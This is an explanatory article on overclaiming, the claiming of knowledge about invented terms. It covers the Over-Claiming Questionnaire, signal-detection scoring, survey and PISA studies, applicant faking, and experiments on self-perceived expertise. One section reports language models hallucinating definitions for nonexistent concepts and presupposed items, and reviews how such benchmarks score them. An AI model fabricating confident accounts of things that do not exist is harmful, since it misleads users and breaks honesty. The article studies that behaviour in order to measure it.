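# Overclaiming knowledge of nonexistent terms in people and language models

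## What overclaiming is and how it is scored

Overclaiming means claiming to know something that does not exist. Psychologists study it with lists that mix real and invented terms. In one study, a hundred people rated how well they knew 15 terms from personal finance. Most were real, such as inflation, home equity and Roth IRA (an American retirement account), but the researchers had made up three: pre-rated stocks, fixed-rate deduction and annualized credit. The people who thought they knew the most about finance were also the most likely to claim knowledge of the invented terms, the Association for Psychological Science reported in *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge*.

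A foil is an invented item placed among real ones to catch false claims of knowledge. Anyone who claims to know what "annualized credit" is must be wrong, because the term is invented, whereas checking a claim to know a real term such as "home equity" requires a further test. Some respondents who claim to know a foil may be bluffing, while others may sincerely mistake it for a term they once met.

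Studies of overclaiming deal with two kinds of "expertise". Self-perceived expertise is how much a person believes they know about a subject. In the finance study, participants rated their knowledge of personal finance in general, apart from their ratings of the 15 terms. Measured knowledge is how much a person knows according to an objective test, such as a quiz with right and wrong answers. People's opinions of their own abilities correlate only weakly with their test results. *Measuring cognitive ability with the overclaiming technique* (Paulhus and Harms, 2004) cites a review in which self-reports of intelligence rarely correlated above .25 with test scores among college students, or above .40 in the general population (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning, who ran the finance study, therefore measured the two separately. Their paper,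 *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (2015), reports that self-perceived financial knowledge predicted overclaiming independently of actual knowledge. The statement that "experts overclaim" is therefore unclear unless it specifies which kind of expertise was studied.

Rating a term as familiar is also different from explaining it. People in overclaiming studies mostly rate terms, while language models mostly explain them. The finance participants only had to rate annualized credit, and a low rating may mean only "I think I have come across this". Explaining a nonexistent term requires making up a definition, and perhaps a use or an origin.

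### Language models, hallucination and abstention

A language model is a computer program that calculates how probable each possible next token, a word or fragment of a word, is in a given text. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation. Developers first train it on an enormous body of text, adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, so that the token that really came next receives a higher probability. The training text for OLMo-7B, an open research model, contains more than 2.3 trillion tokens, according to *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026), a test of language models with invented terms. After this training, the model simply continues text, so it may follow a question with another question. Developers therefore train it further, on sample conversations and on judgements about which of several replies is better, until it answers as an assistant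 would.

Researchers call fluent model output that has no basis in fact a hallucination. A model abstains when it declines to answer, says it does not know the term, or says the term may not exist. For example, a model asked what annualized credit is would be abstaining if it said the phrase is not a standard financial term, and hallucinating if it defined the phrase as the yearly value of a borrower's credit line and gave a formula.

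Hallucination covers more than overclaiming. A model asked for papers on mortgage default may list one that nobody wrote, in which case the model itself produced the nonexistent item. If a user instead types in the title of a nonexistent paper and asks for a summary, the user has supplied the item and the model could have rejected it. Only the request for a summary resembles the psychologists' test, because the user has presented a foil and can count how often the model accepts it. The request for papers involves no set number of foils, so there is no total to divide the errors by. A single reply can contain both faults, as when a summary of a nonexistent paper cites other papers that do not exist.

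### The Over-Claiming Questionnaire

*The Over-Claiming Technique* (Paulhus, Harms and colleagues, 2003) traces the term to Phillips and Clancy, who in 1972 asked people in a consumer survey how familiar they were with a set of nonexistent items, then added up the ratings. Because every item was invented, the score measured false claims but not how the same person responds to real items. Twenty years later, Stanovich and Cunningham mixed real authors with an equal number of invented ones and subtracted the rate at which people claimed to know the invented authors from the rate for the real ones. They wanted to measure knowledge of authors and treated false claims as a source of error to remove.

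The Over-Claiming Questionnaire, which Delroy Paulhus and Nadine Bruce presented in 1990, made overclaiming a subject of its own. It has 150 items in ten categories. Five are in the humanities: history, language, fine arts, works of literature, and writers and their characters. Three cover the life sciences, the physical sciences, and law together with social science. The other two cover popular culture and consumer products then on sale.

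Most of the real items come from the appendix to E. D. Hirsch's book *Cultural Literacy*, which lists some 4,600 things that Hirsch thought an educated American should recognise. Each category has 12 real items and 3 foils, for a total of 120 real items and 30 foils in the questionnaire.

Respondents write a number beside each item. The version that Paulhus and colleagues published in 2003 uses a seven-point scale, from 0 ("never heard of it") to 6 ("know it very well"). Many descriptions give five points because they refer to other versions. The University of British Columbia's page *The Over-Claiming Technique (OCT)*, for example, has a scale from 1 ("never heard of it") to 5 ("completely familiar"), on which any answer above 1 to a foil suggests overclaiming. The scoring logic is much the same for both scales. There is no time limit, and in one of the studies by Paulhus and Harms nobody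 needed more than 15 minutes. The Paulhus Lab's *Overclaiming* describes the group's later versions on fashion, sports, television and English vocabulary.

The real items on the physical sciences page are Manhattan Project, asteroid, nuclear fusion, atomic number, hydroponics, alloy, plate tectonics, photon, centripetal force, nebula, particle accelerator and satellite. Mixed in among them are three foils, cholarine, ultralipid and plates of parallax. The designers wanted the foils to look plausible to non-experts, but Paulhus and colleagues point out that this can make people with a little knowledge more likely to make a false claim. "Cholarine" may attract people who have heard of chlorine, some of whom may take it for a misprint, while people who have never heard of chlorine have no reason to fall for it.

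Bing and Davison present one of the shorter forms in *Measuring Faking Using the Overclaiming Instrument*. It has 17 real items and 8 foils, including meta-toxins, sentence stigma and shunt-word. To detect job applicants who fake their answers on personality tests, they score overclaiming from the foils alone. Paulhus and colleagues use the real items as well.

### From ratings to scores

The scorer turns ratings into counts by choosing a cutoff on the scale and treating every rating above it as a claim to know the term. Each answer then falls into one of four categories, depending on whether the term is real and whether the respondent claimed to know it.

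| | The item is real | The item is a foil |
|---|---|---|
| Respondent claims to know it | hit | false alarm |
| Respondent does not claim to know it | miss | correct rejection |

The hit rate, H, is the share of real items that the respondent claims to know. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of foils that the respondent claims to know. These two rates also determine the rates of misses and correct rejections, which are 1 − H and 1 − F. For example, a respondent with a hit rate of 0.80 has missed 0.20 of the real items.

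A student filling in the physical sciences page might give eight of the twelve real terms a 3 or more, two a 1 and two a 0. She gives the foil cholarine a 2 and the other two foils a 0. If the scorer draws the line between 0 and 1, she has ten hits out of twelve (H = 0.83) and one false alarm out of three (F = 0.33). If the line is between 2 and 3, she has eight hits (H = 0.67) and no false alarms. A seven-point scale has six places to draw the line. Paulhus and colleagues calculate their scores at all six and average them, so a confident claim on a foil counts more than a hesitant one.

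In their first study, with 137 students at a Canadian university, the most lenient cutoff gave an overall hit rate of .44 and a false-alarm rate of .25. This means the average student claimed at least faint familiarity with about 53 of the 120 real items and seven or eight of the 30 nonexistent ones.

Researchers combine the two rates using signal detection theory. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a paper that applies the theory to language models, describes an observer who reports a signal whenever the evidence for it passes a threshold. For a list of terms, the evidence is how familiar each term feels. Real terms feel more familiar than foils on average, but familiarity varies within both groups, so a well-made foil may feel more familiar than an obscure real term. On a scale of familiarity, the two groups form overlapping bell curves, with the foils' curve to the left of the real terms'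 curve. The respondent claims to know every term to the right of the threshold.

Two numbers describe this picture. Discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves, and it measures how well the respondent separates real items from foils. Bias, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the point halfway between the centres. A low threshold means that the respondent claims readily, so lower values of c mean more readiness to claim. The formulas are:

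d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z takes a proportion and gives the point that has that proportion of the area under the standard bell curve to its left, measured in standard deviations from the centre. Half the area lies to the left of the centre, so z(0.50) is 0. About 84 per cent lies to the left of the point one standard deviation above the centre, so z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. Equal steps in the proportion change z more near 0 and 1 than near 0.50, so going from 0.95 to 0.99 raises z much more than going from 0.50 to 0.54.

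The formulas follow from the positions of the two centres and the threshold on the familiarity scale. If zero is halfway between the centres, real terms average d′/2 and foils average −d′/2. With the threshold at c, the share of real terms that pass it has a z of d′/2 − c, and the share of foils that pass has a z of −d′/2 − c. Subtracting the second z from the first gives d′. Adding them gives −2c, so the formula for bias divides the sum by two and reverses its sign.

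Three imaginary respondents, Ann, Ben and Cleo, show the scores at work. (The last two columns come from unrounded values of z.)

| Respondent | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.00 | −1.41 | 1.41 | 0.70 |
| Ben | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.84 | −0.52 | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| Cleo | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.64 | 0.25 | 1.39 | −0.95 |

Cleo claims 60 per cent of the foils and Ann only 8 per cent, but all three people have a d′ near 1.4, which means that they separate real terms from invented ones about equally well. They differ in how much familiarity they require before they claim a term. Cleo requires very little, while Ann requires so much that she also fails to claim half of the real terms. Someone who saw only the foil results would mistake this for a difference in knowledge and conclude that Cleo has hardly any idea what exists, while Ann knows her field.

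Another respondent, Dan, claims 30 per cent of the foils, as Ben does, but only 35 per cent of the real terms, which gives him a d′ of 0.14 and a c of 0.45. Dan can barely tell real terms from invented ones and is fairly reluctant to claim anything, whereas Ben tells them apart well and claims more freely. Because their false-alarm rates are identical, researchers also need the responses to real terms to separate ignorance of what exists from readiness to claim.

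Paulhus and colleagues give two practical reasons for preferring c to the plain false-alarm rate. False-alarm rates often rise and fall with hit rates, so they partly reflect honest reports of knowledge. They also use only 30 of the 150 answers, which makes them less reliable than a score that uses all of them. The researchers still accept the false-alarm rate as a measure of overclaiming if the analyst also controls statistically for the hit rate. They reject beta, a better-known index of bias, because it approaches its neutral value as d′ falls. Someone like Dan, who knows very little, would therefore look unbiased on beta whatever he claimed.

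The sign of c varies between publications because Paulhus and colleagues reverse it, so that high values mean more readiness to claim. On their scale Cleo would score 0.95 and Ann −0.70. Paulhus and Harms also describe a simpler pair of scores, which they call the common-sense pair. Accuracy is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, and bias is the sum of the two. On this accuracy score Ann, Ben and Cleo get 0.42, 0.50 and 0.35, which puts Ben ahead of the others even though their d′ values are almost the same. But in Paulhus and Harms's first study, both accuracy scores predicted IQ test results about equally well, with standardised coefficients of .51 and .52.

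The formulas assume that familiarity varies as much among foils as among real terms. Where this is false, d′ changes somewhat with the threshold. If a respondent claims no foils, F = 0 and z(F) has no finite value, so the scorer has to substitute a small proportion, such as half a foil out of thirty. The choice of terms on the list may also matter. Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning argue that overclaiming depends on the informational context, in an article that the management journal OBHDP (2025) announced in *New article in OBHDP (March 19th, 2025)*. Rates from two different lists are therefore not directly comparable.

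Separating accuracy (d′) from bias (c) also makes it possible to distinguish measured ability from self-perceived expertise. In a preliminary study of 44 students reported by Paulhus and Harms, the accuracy score correlated .48 with an IQ test and .08 with the students' ratings of their own knowledge. The bias score, on which higher values mean a greater readiness to claim knowledge, correlated .14 with the IQ test and .40 with self-rated knowledge. The sample was small, as Paulhus and Harms concede, and an IQ test does not measure knowledge of a subject. The accuracy and bias scores are also sometimes related, correlating at .21 in the first study of Paulhus and colleagues and at −.26 in that of Paulhus and Harms. Someone can be both accurate and biased, such as a person who knows literature well but still claims to know every invented author who sounds vaguely familiar. Paulhus and colleagues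 interpret this readiness to claim knowledge as self-enhancement, an inflated view of oneself.

### The same scores for language models

The scheme carries over to language models with few changes. The tester asks a model about invented terms and records whether each reply abstains. Jung and Gonen count any information about a nonexistent concept as hallucination, so their hallucination rate is the share of replies that do not abstain. In the questionnaire's terms, this is the false-alarm rate, and an abstention on an invented term is a correct rejection. If the tester also asks about real terms, an abstention on one of those is a miss, and the hit rate is 1 minus the share of abstentions.

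A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero and would be useless. *GeoContext* (2026), a study of models that judge from images whether a claimed location is right, drops raw accuracy as a measure because a model that always answers no is right on every false claim but can't tell true claims from false ones. A test with only invented terms, like the consumer survey of 1972, gives a false-alarm rate but not d′ or c. Jung and Gonen compared invented concepts with common real ones, and the models that abstained most on the invented concepts also tended to abstain more on the real ones. Part of these models' good performance may therefore come from a high threshold, as with Ann, rather than better discrimination.

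However, the match is loose in several places, mainly because models answer in free text and someone has to decide whether each reply is an abstention. Jung and Gonen used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to make this decision. They checked its verdicts on 120 replies against those of four people, and it agreed with them at least as well as they agreed with one another. The verdict is yes or no, but some replies fit neither. A model asked when an invented term originated may answer that no date is on record, which treats the term as real. Jung and Gonen count this as an abstention, although the same belief would produce a false alarm on a questionnaire. The rule makes the opposite error with real concepts. A model that correctly says a concept has no founding date has recognised the concept, but its reply counts as a miss. Such replies made up a larger share of abstentions for common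 real concepts than for invented ones, so the models may look more cautious about real terms than they are.

An abstention can also contain false statements. Jung and Gonen examined 64 abstaining replies and found that 11 of them (17.2 per cent) included false information about related concepts. This doesn't happen on a questionnaire, because a respondent who writes 0 beside cholarine adds nothing else. However, both people and models can score hits on real terms they misunderstand. A student who gives photon a 5 may have the wrong idea of what a photon is, and a model may explain a real term wrongly. The score records only whether they claim to know the term.

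The wording of the question also differs. The Over-Claiming Questionnaire lists bare names and includes "never heard of it" among the printed answers. People ask language models questions, and a question usually takes something for granted, which linguists call its presupposition. "When was X founded?" presupposes that X exists, whereas "Does X exist?" leaves that open. A single model may therefore have a different false-alarm rate for each form of question.

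Finally, tests of models usually have no rating scale. The questionnaire's scale allows six cutoffs for counting a rating as a claim of knowledge. Each cutoff gives a pair of hit and false-alarm rates, and together the pairs show how a respondent's claims decrease as the cutoff rises. A yes-or-no verdict on a reply gives only one pair. Testers can also ask a model to use the scale. *Assessing the nature of large language models* (2023) describes an early attempt with a GPT model, which scored perfectly the first two times. The measure was then dropped from the study. However, the rating a model gives "cholarine" may not match its answer when a user asks what cholarine is for. As a middle course, *GeoContext* reports how confident the models were in their false alarms as well as the false-alarm rate.

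## Questionnaire and survey studies of people who claim to know invented items

### Opinions on invented laws and organisations

Around 1980, the political scientist George Bishop and his colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked national samples of Americans about the "Public Affairs Act of 1975", which does not exist. According to HuffPost, 20 to 40 per cent of respondents gave an opinion in a series of surveys on this and other invented or obscure laws. HuffPost repeated the question with the polling company YouGov while Barack Obama was president.

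Bishop's interviewers, working by telephone or in person, accepted "don't know" as an answer but did not suggest it. In one experiment, offering "haven't thought much about this issue" as an answer reduced the share of respondents who gave an opinion from 24 to 4 per cent. Apparently, most of the people who gave an opinion would have admitted to having none if the question had offered that option.

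YouGov's respondents answer on a screen, where the options usually include "unsure". Of the 334 people who saw the plain version of the question, 15 per cent gave an opinion, with 9 per cent agreeing that Congress should repeal the act and 6 per cent disagreeing. The pollsters then told one sample that Obama wanted the repeal and another that the Republicans in Congress wanted it. Each sample had more than 600 people. In the first, 39 per cent of Republicans and 3 per cent of Democrats disagreed with repeal. In the second, 28 per cent of Democrats and 4 per cent of Republicans disagreed.

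Answers like these are weaker evidence of overclaiming than familiarity ratings on a questionnaire. A question about repeal presupposes that the act exists, and respondents can answer it without claiming to have heard of the act. A Republican who distrusts anything Obama proposes can oppose the repeal while knowing that the act is new to them. The percentages are therefore not strictly false-alarm rates.

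*Pseudo-Opinions in Online Surveys* (Andersen, Mayerl and colleagues, 2023) lists earlier studies of unfamiliar topics, in which rates of pseudo-opinions ranged from 10–15 per cent in face-to-face interviews to about 70 per cent. Andersen and colleagues suspect that the rates vary because the studies differed in subject, survey method and situation.

Researchers disagree about where the opinions come from. Philip Converse proposed in the 1960s that people with no view answer at random. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser objected in 1980 that about two thirds of the people who gave an opinion on an invented "Agricultural Trade Act" were in favour, whereas random answers would have split evenly. Most of the 35 respondents they recorded also made remarks suggesting they were working out what the act might be. In this account, people guess what the item is and then give their real opinion of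 what they guessed.

Andersen and colleagues reply that an uneven split proves little, because people who want to finish quickly may not answer at random. They may, for example, agree with whatever they read. In August 2019 the researchers asked 1,288 adults in Germany whether their opinion of 14 organisations was mostly positive or mostly negative. Six were invented, among them the World Space Agency and the Herbert-Schmaar-Foundation. The faster people answered, the more likely they were to give an opinion on an invented organisation, which fits hasty answering better than careful guesswork. The researchers showed a random part of the sample a "don't know" button, which sharply reduced the number of such opinions but left the link with speed unchanged. However, a quick answer may still rest on a guess, because people can more or less work out from the name what the World Space Agency would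 do.

### Invented mathematics in the PISA survey

The largest study of overclaiming used a questionnaire from the 2012 round of the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), the OECD's test of 15-year-olds in mathematics, science and reading. Many of the pupils rated their familiarity with 16 mathematical concepts on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well, understand the concept". Thirteen were real, such as polygon, cosine and quadratic function. The other three, "proper number", "subjunctive scaling" and "declarative fraction", were foils.

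Jerrim, Parker and Shure (2019), in *Bullshitters. Who Are They and What Do We Know about Their Lives?*, analysed the answers of 40,550 pupils in nine mainly English-speaking countries. They left out other countries because they could not be sure how the foils would translate. They combined each pupil's three ratings into one score, which they took as a measure of the tendency to claim expertise one lacks. The score has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, so the results are group differences in standard deviations rather than false-alarm rates.

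| Country | Boys above girls | Most advantaged quarter above least advantaged | Country average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| United States | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Australia | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| New Zealand | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| England | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Ireland | 0.46 | 0.44 | −0.26 |
| Northern Ireland | 0.35 | not available | −0.27 |
| Scotland | 0.44 | 0.65 | −0.43 |
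| Wales | 0.42 | 0.36 | not available |

Boys overclaimed more than girls in all nine countries, and pupils from better-off homes overclaimed more than pupils from poorer ones in all eight countries with a reported figure. The United States and Canada had the highest average scores and the smallest gaps between boys and girls and between better-off and poorer pupils. Immigrant pupils scored higher than native pupils everywhere except in the United States, where there was no difference. In most countries, differences between schools accounted for less than 3 per cent of the variation in scores.

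The researchers then compared the highest-scoring quarter of pupils with the lowest-scoring quarter. Of the high scorers, 68 per cent were confident that they could work out a car's petrol consumption, against 40 per cent of the low scorers. Some high scorers may have been better at mathematics, so the researchers adjusted for PISA test results, sex, social background and school. The gap on the petrol question was still 19 percentage points, and on the full scale of mathematical confidence it was 0.48 standard deviations. Among pupils with equal measured knowledge, those who thought they knew more overclaimed more, as Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning found among adults asked about finance.

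High scorers also described themselves more favourably in other ways. They were more likely to say that they keep working until everything is perfect, that they make friends easily, and that they would read the manual if their phone stopped sending messages (41 per cent against 29). Pupils who tick flattering or high answers throughout could produce this pattern. Jerrim and colleagues looked for such a tendency in two other questions and did not find it. Pupils in all four quarters reported the same effort on the test, about 7.6 out of 10, and about 80 per cent of each quarter said that they had not skipped a day of school in the past fortnight. This check works only if pupils report their own laziness and truancy honestly. The result also fits poorly with the paper's conclusion, which describes high scorers as giving more socially desirable answers than other pupils.

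### Self-enhancement and ability

Paulhus and colleagues used a bias measure on which people score higher if they more readily claim to know items. They interpreted this bias as self-enhancement and tested that interpretation in four studies of Canadian students, using the Over-Claiming Questionnaire or shorter versions of it.

The 137 students in the first study also took an IQ test and a test of narcissism, meaning inflated self-regard within the normal range. They then met in groups of four or five for 20 minutes a week over seven weeks and rated one another at the end. The bias score predicted narcissism with a standardised coefficient of .35, meaning that among students with equal accuracy scores, one standard deviation more bias went with .35 standard deviations more narcissism. The coefficient was also .35 for how much the other group members thought a student bragged and showed off,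 and it was .30 for self-deceptive enhancement, a scale of exaggerations about oneself that people sincerely believe. Bias was not reliably linked to impression management, which means answering to look good to others.

The accuracy score, by contrast, predicted IQ (.52) and had no reliable link with narcissism. The researchers conclude that the bias score measures self-enhancement independently of ability, but bias also had a small, statistically significant coefficient with IQ (.17), which weakens that conclusion slightly.

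In the second study, the cover sheet told some of the 239 students that certain items did not exist and told the others only that certain items were very difficult. The warning lowered the bias score somewhat, but more narcissistic students overclaimed more by the same margin with or without it. They were also more likely to say afterwards that they had seen the warning, apparently whether or not their sheet contained one.

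In the third study, 76 students were told to answer one short questionnaire honestly and a second to make the best possible impression. All of them knew about the foils and answered anonymously. Their bias scores were clearly higher on the second questionnaire, even though claiming to know a foil there could only expose them as overclaiming. Bias correlated with narcissism at .21 under the honest instructions and .17 under the instructions to impress.

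In the fourth study, 157 students filled in the questionnaire at home, and friends or relatives described how well adjusted the students were. Students with high bias scores reported more self-esteem (.30), but their friends or relatives did not see them as better adjusted than other students. The coefficient for narcissism fell to .19.

In 2004, Paulhus and Harms found that the accuracy score predicted results on two standard IQ tests, with coefficients from .50 to .59. The score also correlated with school grades. Its link with IQ held when people were warned about the foils and when they completed the ratings at home, unsupervised. Later researchers have argued much less about this score than about bias.

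### Later tests of the bias score

Ludeke and Makransky (2016), in *Does the Over-Claiming Questionnaire measure over-claiming?*, tried to repeat the findings on self-enhancement with 704 adults from the general population. They compared self-reported personality with peer reports, and self-reported ability with test scores. People who misrepresent themselves should show a gap, and Paulhus and colleagues had found that the bias score predicted both gaps, with coefficients of .22 and .25. In this larger sample it predicted neither. The bias score was also unrelated to self-deceptive enhancement, and only one of several ways of calculating it was modestly related to narcissism. Bias scores were, however, related to signs of careless responding, in some cases strongly.

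Keller, Bieleke and colleagues (2021), in *Overclaiming is not related to dark triad personality traits*, tested 168 people, mostly students at the University of Konstanz, with real and invented mathematical concepts. Overclaiming was not related to any of the dark triad traits, which are narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others). It was also not related to willingness to take risks, measured by self-ratings, games with money and a computer task in which people pumped up a balloon that might burst. People who were confident of solving mathematical problems overclaimed more, as in the PISA data. Overclaiming did not differ between the sexes, but only a quarter of the sample were men.

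With a sample of 168, a correlation has to reach about .15 to be statistically significant, so the study can rule out a strong relationship but not a weak one. The true correlation with narcissism may well be below .15. Keller and colleagues cite an online study of more than 1,500 people that found a correlation of .12, and a set of four studies with 1,300 people in all that found no meaningful relationship with a trait close to narcissism. The method of analysis explains part of the contrast with the earlier figures. Paulhus and colleagues hold accuracy constant when they relate bias to other variables, which can raise the correlation. In their fourth study, the false-alarm rate correlated .17 with self-esteem, and .26 once they held the hit rate constant. But their coefficient for narcissism still fell from .35 in their first study to .19 in their fourth.

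Other researchers gave 798 students at a German university two overclaiming questionnaires, several established scales of flattering self-description and a test of overconfidence, along with measures of personality and knowledge. They used factor analysis, which sorts measures into groups whose scores rise and fall together. Overclaiming belonged to none of the six groups. *Detecting Applicant Faking With a Context-Specific Overclaiming Questionnaire* describes this as evidence that overclaiming is a distinct indicator of positive distortion. The result does show that the bias score is not just a measure of narcissism or overconfidence, but a score unrelated to positive distortion would also have fallen outside the six groups.

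### Job applicants who fake

If applicants who exaggerate on a personality test also claim to know foils, employers could identify them with a short list of terms. Two early experiments had conflicting results. Bing and colleagues found in 2011 that overclaiming indicated faking among people who imagined that they were applying to a university. Feeney and Goffin found in 2015 hardly any relationship between overclaiming and faking among people who imagined applying for a job in a shop.

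Both experiments used lists of academic terms. Dunlop, Bourdage and colleagues (2019), in *Liar! Liar! (when Stakes are Higher)*, argue that this explains the disagreement, because claiming to know academic terms might help someone get into a university but will not help them sell clothes. People fake, on this view, when they want the prize and think that the lie will help them win it. The researchers ran three studies with lists that suited the job:

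- Among 519 real applicants for posts as firefighters, those who overclaimed more also scored higher on other indicators of faking.
- In an experiment with 252 people, a simulated application raised overclaiming more on a list relevant to the job than on an irrelevant one.
- In a simulated selection with 259 people, participants overclaimed more when they were competing for a place than when they were answering for research, and those who overclaimed while competing behaved worse after selection.

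*Detecting Applicant Faking With a Context-Specific Overclaiming Questionnaire* reports a similar test with a mock scholarship in psychology. The 123 participants, none of them psychology students, rated 36 real psychological terms and 12 foils, such as "visnophobia", first honestly and then as if they badly wanted the scholarship. The average bias score rose from −0.95 to 0.52, an increase of 1.46 standard deviations, while average d′ changed little, from 0.42 to 0.37. When answering as applicants, participants claimed more knowledge of both real terms and foils, as expected from a lower threshold. Their bias scores in this condition also predicted how much faking they admitted to afterwards, with a coefficient of .43.

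These participants were instructed to try to win a scholarship, so the experiment shows that faking can raise the bias score. A high score in an ordinary survey is not necessarily a sign of faking, since respondents there gain nothing by claiming to know a foil. Overclaiming also may not predict later job performance well. The same paper cites a study in which a list tailored to a sales job failed to predict how much people sold.

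### What a false claim may reflect

Researchers have offered four explanations for a claim to know a foil, and each predicts something different.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Deliberate self-presentation | Claims rise when there is something to gain and fall when exposure is likely. |
| Honest misjudgement | Claims continue when nobody is watching, and they go with a high opinion of one's own knowledge. |
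| Careless responding | Claims go with haste and with inattentive answers elsewhere, and the respondent separates real items from foils poorly. |
| Confusion with a similar real term | Claims gather on the foils that resemble real terms, and people who half know the real term are the most likely to make them. |

The applicant studies show that deliberate self-presentation clearly plays a part when people compete for something, but it is a poor explanation of overclaiming in anonymous questionnaires. Paulhus and colleagues found substantial overclaiming in such questionnaires but no link to impression management, and they infer that habitual overclaimers believe what they claim. The effect of warnings complicates this inference somewhat, because hearing that some items are fake could make people more careful whether they had sincerely recognised "cholarine" or had been bluffing.

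Ludeke and Makransky support carelessness as an explanation for overclaiming, and the fast answers in the German opinion survey also suggest it. But if carelessness were hiding a real link between overclaiming and self-enhancement, the link should have appeared when Ludeke and Makransky statistically adjusted for carelessness, and the adjustment made very little difference. Carelessness also cannot fully explain the earlier studies. When Paulhus and Bruce reversed the rating scale for one topic, scores for that topic still correlated with scores for the others, so respondents were not simply ticking the same end of every scale. Their bias scores were also stable over eight weeks, with a correlation of .80.

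People can honestly misjudge what they know without being vain. Paulhus and colleagues mention preliminary evidence from their own laboratory that the bias score partly reflects a general memory tendency unrelated to narcissism. If some people find most things faintly familiar, they will claim more foils whatever they think of themselves, and the link between overclaiming and narcissism will be weak, as it is in the larger samples.

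The PISA data contain the clearest case of confusion between similar terms. Pupils who did well in mathematics were especially likely to say that they had heard of the invented term "proper number", possibly because they were thinking of real numbers. In Ireland, the best quarter in mathematics appeared to overclaim more than the weakest quarter by 0.87 standard deviations. When Jerrim and colleagues allowed for this term working differently for strong pupils, the gap fell to 0.11 and was no longer statistically significant. They left the comparison by mathematical achievement out of their main results. The gap between better-off and poorer pupils also shrank by about 0.2 in Australia, Ireland, Scotland and New Zealand, but it did not disappear.

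When a questionnaire has only three foils, one badly chosen term can change which people appear to overclaim. Longer lists reduce this problem but don't remove it. Ackerman and Ellingsen (2014), in *Vocabulary overclaiming*, point out that researchers influence how many people claim to know a foil by choosing how familiar it sounds. Their study compared people's claims about vocabulary with an objective test and found that more able people overclaimed slightly more, which studies without such a test had not shown.

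The choice of foils also matters to the dispute about narcissism. Paulhus and colleagues state that they kept foils that helped distinguish narcissists from other people. A list chosen this way is likely to correlate with narcissism in the sample used to choose it, and somewhat less in new samples. Foils chosen without regard to narcissism do not inflate the correlation in this way.

Better foils would still not show the direction of causation, because nearly all the findings on personality and confidence are correlations from a single occasion. A pupil may claim to know "declarative fraction" because she thinks she is good at mathematics, or she may think she is good at mathematics because so many of its terms, including some invented ones, look familiar to her. Adjusting for test results does not distinguish between these explanations, since both are possible at any level of measured knowledge.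 To find out whether self-perceived expertise causes overclaiming, researchers have to change how expert people feel and see whether their claims change.

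## Experiments that raise or lower people's sense of expertise

In the last of the five studies in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning used a geography quiz to raise or lower people's sense of expertise. In the other four, they measured how expert people already felt and compared this with what those people claimed to know. Fradera (2015), in *Experts are especially prone to claiming they know more than they do*, reports a total of 570 participants across the five studies.

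### Self-ratings and invented terms

In Studies 1a and 1b, which were about personal finance, people who thought they knew more about the subject were more likely to claim knowledge of nonexistent terms such as "annualized credit," regardless of how much they actually knew. The Association for Psychological Science's *Impossible Knowledge* reports that the hundred or so participants rated their own knowledge of finance and compared themselves with the average American.

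The researchers had to hold measured knowledge constant because people who know more about finance also tend to rate themselves somewhat higher. Without that adjustment, people might have claimed to know the foils because they knew many similar real terms, regardless of their opinion of themselves. No test captures everything that people know, so the self-ratings may still reflect some real knowledge that the test missed, but this probably did not create the link between self-ratings and overclaiming. *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?* (Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning, 2024) found that people with more real knowledge overclaim less, an effect described as modest in the journal OBHDP (2024). Any real knowledge left in the self-ratings should therefore have weakened the link slightly.

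A sample of 100 gives only a rough estimate of a correlation's strength. If a study of that size finds a correlation of .40, the true value could plausibly lie from about .22 to .55.

Both measures were also self-ratings. Someone who tends to give high ratings may rate both her knowledge of finance and her familiarity with "annualized credit" highly, without the first judgement influencing the second. Study 2 addressed this problem by comparing topics. People who felt expert in a particular topic, such as biology, overclaimed in that topic specifically, whereas a habit of giving high ratings, carelessness, or a tendency to find most things faintly familiar would have raised claims in every topic alike. Fradera adds that the relationship held when the researchers adjusted for people's overall confidence in their general knowledge.

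Studies 1a, 1b and 2 are correlational, so they don't show whether feeling expert leads people to overclaim or the other way round.

### The warning experiment

Self-perceived experts might also be bluffing. Someone who thinks she is good at biology may not want to admit that "meta-toxins" means nothing to her. In Study 3, the researchers warned 49 participants, but not the others, that some of the listed terms were made up. The warning gives bluffers a reason to stop, since claiming a made-up term would expose them, and it lets people who like to show off do so by spotting the fakes instead. If bluffing explained why self-perceived experts claim to know more made-up terms than other people do, the difference should have shrunk among those warned.

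According to Fradera, warned participants were more cautious in general and chose "never heard of it" more often, but those who felt expert still claimed more foils than the others. Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning conclude that impression management does not drive the relationship between feeling expert and overclaiming.

The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. A warning raises the risk of exposure, but it may not reduce people's desire to look knowledgeable. To claim knowledge of meta-toxins, a person has to accept that the term exists and then say that she knows it, and the warning mainly affects the first judgement. Someone who wrongly decides that the term is real can bluff about it without expecting to be caught. People who feel expert in biology may be especially sure that they can pick out the fakes, in which case the warning would deter them least.

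Research on hiring shows that much faking can continue despite a warning. *To Fake or Not to Fake* describes job interviews in which a warning that interviewers could identify faking reduced exaggeration and invention. Warned interviewees felt less able to fake but were no less willing to do it. *Evaluation of warning strategies to reduce faking during military recruitment* cites several studies in which warnings reduced faking by 30 to 50 per cent, and others in which the reduction was much smaller. Recruitment warnings usually threaten applicants with disqualification, whereas the participants in Study 3 learned only that some terms were invented.

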